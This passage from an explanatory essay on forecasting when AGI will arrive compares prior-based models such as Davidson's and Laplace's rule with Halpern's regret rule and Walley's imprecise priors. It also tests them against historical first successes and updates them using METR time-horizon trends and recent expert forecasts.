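Davidson also calculated that the central estimate would become 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. It had not, under his definition, but the figure rests on an outdated forecast of compute. His central case assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036, which allowed for about 4.3 tenfold increases in compute after GPT-3. By July 2025, 3.2 of those increases had already occurred, with Grok 4.

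### Halpern's objection

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the study before publication, thought Davidson's number was probably as reasonable as any other, but he objected to the goal of producing a single number. A person who knows that a coin is fair and a person who knows nothing about its bias may both put the chance of heads at one half, but only the first has good grounds for that figure. Averaging many models into one probability similarly hides whether the result rests on knowledge or ignorance. Halpern also doubted that the list of models was complete, since a government might turn against AI research, for example, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI.

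The models already include part of what he wants, because the number of virtual successes measures how firmly a forecaster holds a probability. That information disappears only when someone has to act on the current probability.

Halpern would therefore keep the models separate, update their weights on the evidence, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case weighted regret. Regret is the gap between the payoff of the chosen action and that of the best one. In his reply, Davidson illustrated the rule with a decision about funding AI safety research. Investing has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. Of five equally weighted models, one implies that AGI is near and four that it is far away. The expected payoff of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected payoff would not invest. But the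 worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so Halpern's rule favours investing.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule. Adding 95 more models in which AGI is far away would leave the worst regrets unchanged, so one alarming model could determine the decision despite 99 others. Updating helps somewhat. In the example with three first-trial probabilities, the most optimistic model now has only about an eighth of the weight of the most pessimistic, and Halpern's rule would scale down the optimistic model's regrets accordingly. In the funding decision, the rule would stop favouring investment once the alarming model had less than half the weight of each of the others.

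Davidson accepted that averaging the models suits people who maximise expected payoff but may not suit others. He had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and comparing decision rules would have required listing possible actions and their payoffs for different arrival dates. He also agreed that the study probably missed some considerations, and said readers should treat it as one perspective on the question.

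### Ranges instead of a single prior

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a way to forecast without choosing one prior. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains that Walley fixes the total number of virtual observations, s, and keeps every way of dividing them between successes and failures. Before any trials, the chance of success can be anything from 0 to 1. After n failures it lies between

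0 and s/(n + s)

For AGI in 2027, the probability ranges from 0 to 1.4% if s is 1 and from 0 to 2.8% if s is 2. For the ten years up to the end of 2036, the same sets of priors give 0 to 12.5% and 0 to 23%, respectively. The set with s = 1 includes the Jeffreys prior, and the set with s = 2 includes Laplace's.

Someone still has to choose s. Bernard points out that a value near zero leads to overconfidence after very few observations, while an unlimited value leaves the range at 0 to 1 whatever the evidence. Philosophers call this second problem belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it doesn't affect sets of priors that start with different probabilities but update at the same rate, as they do when s is fixed. With a record of only failures, though, only the upper end of the range moves, because the lower end stays at zero until the first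 success.

Lecture slides from North Carolina State University (2022) describe Walley's starting set as "almost vacuous", but with s = 1 or s = 2 it excludes Davidson's prior of 1/300, because that prior contains 300 virtual observations. Setting s to 300 would include it, but would also raise the upper limit for 2027 to 300/370, or 81%. Walley's method represents ignorance well, but it has no good way to use the knowledge that ambitious projects usually take a long time.

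Martin and colleagues use a "possibilistic" method, which needs no prior and scores each value of p from 0 to 1 for how compatible it is with the record. The score is the total probability, assuming that value is true, of all results that fit it no better than the actual result does. For 70 failures, values of p close to zero score 1, and values above about 4.3% a year score less than 0.05. This cutoff nearly matches the one from the rule of three.

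A hypothesis that covers many values of p gets the highest of their scores, whereas probabilities would be added together. A forecaster therefore can't make a claim look well supported by combining many weakly supported possibilities. The method also leaves open whether AGI is possible, since "p is zero" and "p is above zero" both score 1.

The method can still produce a single estimate, by minimising the worst-case expected error. For unbroken runs of up to 30 identical results, Martin and colleagues found that this estimate generally falls between those of Laplace and Jeffreys. If the pattern holds for 70 failures, the estimated chance of AGI in 2027 would be between 0.7% and 1.4%. They see the absence of a prior as an advantage, but admit that assuming no prior knowledge is unrealistic and are working on ways to include such knowledge. Leaving it out is a serious limitation for AGI, because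 prior knowledge is the main reason for preferring 1/300 to 1/2.

### Making decisions with a range

A range shows a decision-maker whether the differences between models affect the decision. For example, a precaution might be useful only if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, for which Davidson's range is 1% to 18%. If the precaution costs 0.5% of what it would then save, it is worth buying at every probability in that range, and if it costs 30%, it is worth buying at none of them. If it costs 10%, the decision depends on which model is used, and a decision-maker who saw only the central estimate of 8% would not know that.

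A range of probabilities often leaves a decision unsettled. For example, if a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, someone whose probability is 2.6% will buy it for less than $2.60 and sell it for more. Someone with Walley's range of 0 to 12.5% will pay nothing for it and won't sell it for less than $12.50, so at any price in between they do neither. The lower bound of zero is especially awkward for a planner, because it means no precaution is clearly worth its cost, however cheap. To reach a decision, the planner has to add a rule such as Halpern's or go back to weighting the models, and either brings back some of the judgement the range was meant to avoid.

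## Checking the forecast against past first successes and present progress

A planner who weights several models needs some reason to trust one more than another. The planner can find reasons by testing the same formulas on goals that people pursued long before anyone tried to build AGI, and by examining the present state of AI, which a count of failures leaves out.

### What a fair test requires

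The main danger in testing a forecasting rule on history is choosing the cases after learning how they ended. A tester can avoid this by taking a list of goals that people wrote down at some past date and keeping every one, including those nobody ever reached. For each goal, the tester defines success, picks a starting date, counts the failed years up to the date of the list, and uses only that count to calculate the chance of success over a fixed period. The tester looks up the outcomes only after these steps, and then scores the forecasts.

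Davidson proposed a test of this kind using a list from 1920 but did not run it. The test of Laplace's rule on 206 mathematical conjectures, described earlier, has a similar design, but no result appears to be public.

An old list would be valuable because the models' predictions differ more over a century. Suppose the 1920 list held 40 goals on which serious work had just begun. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 implies about 20 successes by 2020, 1/300 implies 10, and 1/1000 implies fewer than four. A ten-year test is much weaker. For 100 goals that had each gone unmet through 70 years of work, the expected number of successes over the next decade is 2.6 under 1/300 and 0.9 under 1/1000. Seeing no successes would have a probability of 7% under 1/300 and 39% under 1/1000, which is not enough to choose between them with much confidence.

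Someone could also list goals that have not yet been achieved and track how many succeed from now on. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's forum post about Davidson's study suggests that the same prior should work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If each starts today with a 1/300 chance of success per year, the expected number of successes among the four in ten years is 0.13, so the list would have to be far longer to provide much evidence by 2036.

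The scoring rule also affects how much a forecaster is penalized for ruling out first successes. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If one goal in ten succeeds, a forecaster who gave each goal 10% scores 0.09, and one who gave each goal zero scores 0.10, which is only slightly worse. A logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the goal succeeds. Adding up the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which is how Bayes' rule compares models.

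### Flight, fusion, gold and perpetual motion

Four goals show how such a test works. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, so powered flight had 103 failed years by the end of 1902. Fusion ignition here means getting more energy out of a fusion reaction than lasers delivered to the target. The first laser dates from 1960, and the National Ignition Facility in California achieved ignition in December 2022, so ignition had 61 failed years by the end of 2021. Alchemists were trying to make gold by about AD 300, and designs for perpetual motion machines go back to about 1150, but nobody has made gold cheaply from lead or built a perpetual motion machine.

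At the end of 1902, Laplace's rule gave flight an 8.8% chance within ten years, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave it 2.4%. For fusion at the end of 2021, the figures were 14% and 2.7%. These comparisons favor Laplace's rule only because they start just before the success, at a date nobody could have picked without hindsight. In 1799, the same rule gave flight a 91% chance within ten years. A fair test has to cover the whole record, so the table shows the probability that each model gave to all the failed years and, for flight and fusion, to success within the next ten years.

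| Goal | Failed years | Laplace's rule | Start at 1/300 | Start at 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 103, then success | 0.08% | 1.8% | 0.82% |
| Fusion ignition | 61, then success | 0.22% | 2.2% | 0.88% |
| Cheap gold from lead | 1,726 | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Perpetual motion | 876 | 0.11% | 25% | 53% |

Laplace's rule now does worst in every row, at least ten times worse than 1/300. Together, the four cases barely favour either 1/300 or 1/1000. Flight and fusion favour 1/300 by a combined factor of 5.6, while gold and perpetual motion favour 1/1000 by 5.2. Testing the models only on famous inventions would have strongly supported 1/300, while adding one more failure as old as perpetual motion would put 1/1000 ahead by nearly two to one. The result therefore depends on which cases are chosen, and this matters because the two models' forecasts for AGI by 2036 differ by a factor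 of almost three.

The definitions are also open to dispute. The facility's lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to the target but drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. If success means producing more energy than the whole facility uses, laser fusion still has a record of only failures.

Perpetual motion shows a different weakness. After 876 failed years, the model that starts at 1/300 still gives a 0.8% chance of success in the next ten. Physicists put the chance at practically zero, because such a machine would break the laws of thermodynamics. They learned this by studying heat and energy, and could not have learned it just by counting failed machines.

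### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Some forecasts about AI were recorded in advance and have been tested against what happened. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes.

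Superforecasters and experts forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

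Whether counting failures would have done better depends on the starting date. If a forecaster at the end of 2022 had counted calendar years from 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 4.3% chance of gold by 2025, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given 0.8%. But researchers set Olympiad gold as a formal challenge for AI only in 2019. If the forecaster had counted just the three contests from 2020 to 2022, Laplace's rule would have given 3/7, or 43%. The later date looks better given the outcome, but a single success can't show whether 43% was a sound estimate or too high, as the rule's estimates were for flight.

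Language models also did much better than forecasters expected on tests of competition mathematics, academic knowledge and reading long texts. Across these three tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So the results don't justify raising forecasts for new technology in general.

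Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

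The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule therefore benefits from the scoring weakness described above, since it necessarily misses every first success but a score dominated by non-events hides this. The trends' strong performance is more useful for forecasting AGI, because it suggests that a forecaster with a good measure of progress should hesitate before departing from its trend.

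The tournament offers little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's views on those risks (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

People who have scored later AI forecasts disagree about the usual direction of error, mainly because they scored different forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger tracks the loudest public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September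 2026 were wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Progress in the scenario is extremely fast in 2027, so two thirds of its pace is still fast.

### Near misses and precursors

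In July 2024, a year before AI first reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points there, one short of gold. A forecaster who counted each year from 1956 as a trial, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, would have recorded this as another failure and given a 0.27% chance of gold in 2025. Anyone who had seen the score would have given a much higher probability.

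A similar warning preceded fusion's first success. In August 2021, the National Ignition Facility produced about 70% as much energy as its lasers delivered. Before the Wright brothers' flight, Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides, and Samuel Langley had flown unmanned steam-powered models more than half a mile.

Precursors can also mislead, and a list of those that came before successes omits the ones that no success followed. In 1997 the Joint European Torus, which confines hot fuel with magnets, produced about two thirds as much fusion power as the power heating the fuel. No magnetic machine had beaten that ratio 25 years later. Physicists at CERN have turned lead into gold, but only in trillionths of a gram, so they are hardly nearer to doing it cheaply. A near miss is strong evidence that success is close if people have been closing the kind of gap that remains, but weak evidence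 if the last step involves a different obstacle.

Davidson makes a simple adjustment for evidence of this kind. Someone who looked at AI in 2021 and felt sure that AGI was still several years away could count the years up to 2025 as failures in advance. This adjustment lowered Davidson's central estimate from 8.0% to the 4.6% given in the previous section. It removes the probability assigned to the excluded years, and the extra failures also reduce the forecast for the remaining years. In the AGI example, ruling out 2027 to 2029 lowers the forecast from 10/379 (2.6%) to 7/379 (1.8%).

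In 2021, few people would have objected to a forecast that ruled out general AI within the next few years. In 2026, forecasters disagree about whether it will arrive that soon, so anyone who rules out the next few years needs an argument about what current systems still can't do and how long those gaps will take to close.

Measured progress can replace the count of failures when the measure has a known threshold for success and progress is steady enough to extrapolate. Laser fusion had such a threshold, because ignition was defined as a ratio of one between the fusion energy released and the laser energy delivered. Once an experiment had reached 0.7, the 61 years of failure were almost irrelevant to the forecast. No existing scale has an agreed threshold for AGI, and until one does, a trend is better used to adjust the odds.

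### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, because the five hours refers to the human expert's time.

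Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling METR originally found for 2019 to 2025. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

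The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) revised the test in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

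One forecast shows how hard horizon estimates are to interpret. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

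Suppose AGI required a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to double 6.2 more times from 27 hours, which would take 22 months at the current pace. Reaching a horizon of a working lifetime, 80,000 hours, would take about three and a half years, or under seven years at the older, slower pace. If some such horizon amounted to AGI and the trend held, AGI would arrive well before 2036. The forecast therefore depends much less on the exact doubling time than on whether any horizon amounts to AGI.

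There are good reasons for doubt. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would let AI replace a leading company's software engineers. Replacing those engineers is a far narrower goal than AGI. Multiplying task length by a given factor also doesn't add a fixed amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

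The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by rewarding correct answers automatically. METR's November tests included some work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but those tasks have no comparable trend line.

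Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For an 80% success rate, he estimates the benchmark horizon of the best model in September 2026 at 26.7 hours, while the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. This gap of more than a hundredfold is probably overstated, because Naam derived the benchmark figure from a separate index of AI capability and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even a tenfold gap would show that a long horizon on well-defined problems does not carry over directly to ordinary work.

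The trend still has some value. An AI that could do virtually all cognitive work would have very long horizons, so a forecaster should expect horizons to grow on the way to AGI. But they might also grow for years in software and mathematics while other work lagged behind.

### Current forecasts for AGI

The newest forecasts range over more than two decades, partly because they predict different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which a panel of experts and superforecasters gave a median arrival date for AGI of 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This definition allows a higher cost than Davidson's and leaves out a tenth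 of the work.

At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated in November that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks had a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also expected AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Estimate |
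|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus, November 2026 | One system passes a hard Turing test and other tests, including assembling a model car | April 2030 |
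| Expert and superforecaster panel, spring 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work | Median of 2050 |

Lee points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, defines the terms of its other predictions but not of this one. Of its ten predictions the year before, two came true, five partly did and three failed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition as both too strict and too loose. It requires robotic skills that many useful systems would lack, yet a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

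Opinion has changed a lot since 2022, when 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on the Metaculus definition. In that year's tournament, superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

### Updating the forecast by odds

A forecaster who accepts the count as a starting point can add new evidence using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

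new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI comes by 2036)/(chance of the evidence if it does not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The count gives AGI a 10/379 chance by the end of 2036, so the odds are 10 to 369. If the current state of AI is 20 times as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the new odds are 200 to 369, which is a probability of 200/569, or 35%.

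The next table applies several likelihood ratios to three of the earlier forecasts.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.93% (1/1000) | Starting from 2.6% (1/300) | Starting from 12.3% (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5% | 12% | 41% |
| 20 | 16% | 35% | 74% |
| 100 | 48% | 73% | 93% |

Working backwards from a forecast shows how strong the forecaster must think the evidence is. Raising the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 37. The panel's median of 2050 implies about a 25% chance by 2036 if the yearly chance is constant, which requires a ratio of 12. Lifland and colleagues need a ratio of roughly 200 to 700 to raise the chance of AGI in 2027 from the count's 0.27% to between 35% and 65%.

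### Judging the likelihood ratio

Today's AI looks like what would come shortly before AGI, but the likelihood ratio depends just as much on how likely AI would be to look like this if AGI were still more than ten years away. If that chance is one in ten, the ratio can't exceed 10, however well the evidence fits an early arrival.

Worlds where AGI comes in 2040 or 2050 might look much the same in 2026 as worlds where it comes by 2036. The model that starts at 1/300 gives AGI a 2.6% chance of arriving from 2027 to 2036, 4.9% from 2037 to 2056, and 92.5% after that. If the evidence rules out any date after 2056 but doesn't distinguish between earlier dates, the forecast for 2036 becomes 2.6% divided by the remaining 7.5%, or 35%. A ratio of 20 is therefore equivalent to learning only that AGI will arrive within 30 years.

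Someone who thinks systems like those of 2026 could easily appear even if AGI were still a century away should use a lower ratio. If such systems were a tenth as likely in worlds with AGI a century away as in worlds with AGI within 30 years, the ratio would be about 7 and the forecast 16%. A forecast above 20% requires evidence that distinguishes AGI in 2036 from AGI in 2056, such as a trend toward a known threshold for AGI or signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

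Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on evidence of the latter kind. METR estimated in a report that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was under 4%. Such a surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but the estimate concerns one company, and METR published the report with heavy redactions.

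A forecaster can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given the arrival date of AGI. Time horizons, mathematical proofs and coding speed all depend on the same few models. If five results each had a ratio of 3 and were independent, the combined ratio would be 243 and the forecast would rise from 2.6% to 87%. If all five reflected one underlying improvement, the combined ratio would be 3 and the forecast would rise to 7.5%. The forecaster should ask how surprising each new result is, given those already counted. For example, another AI-assisted proof of a well-known conjecture would add less for someone who has already counted AI's earlier advances in mathematics.

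Other people's forecasts carry the same risk. Lifland and colleagues changed theirs largely because of METR's report, so a forecaster who has read that report should not count this change as separate support. Most of the people in the table of current forecasts follow the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

The starting forecast can also include some of the evidence already. Davidson's compute-based models give AGI a higher chance because training runs have grown so quickly, and larger training runs are one cause of the longer time horizons. Someone who starts from the 12% that such a model gives if compute keeps growing at its recent pace should therefore use a lower ratio for the horizons than someone who starts from 2.6%. Evidence against AGI can be counted twice too. No system met Davidson's definition in 2026,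 and the forecast already includes that year as the seventieth failure, so a forecaster who also lowers the chance of AGI because AI isn't there yet is counting the same failure again.
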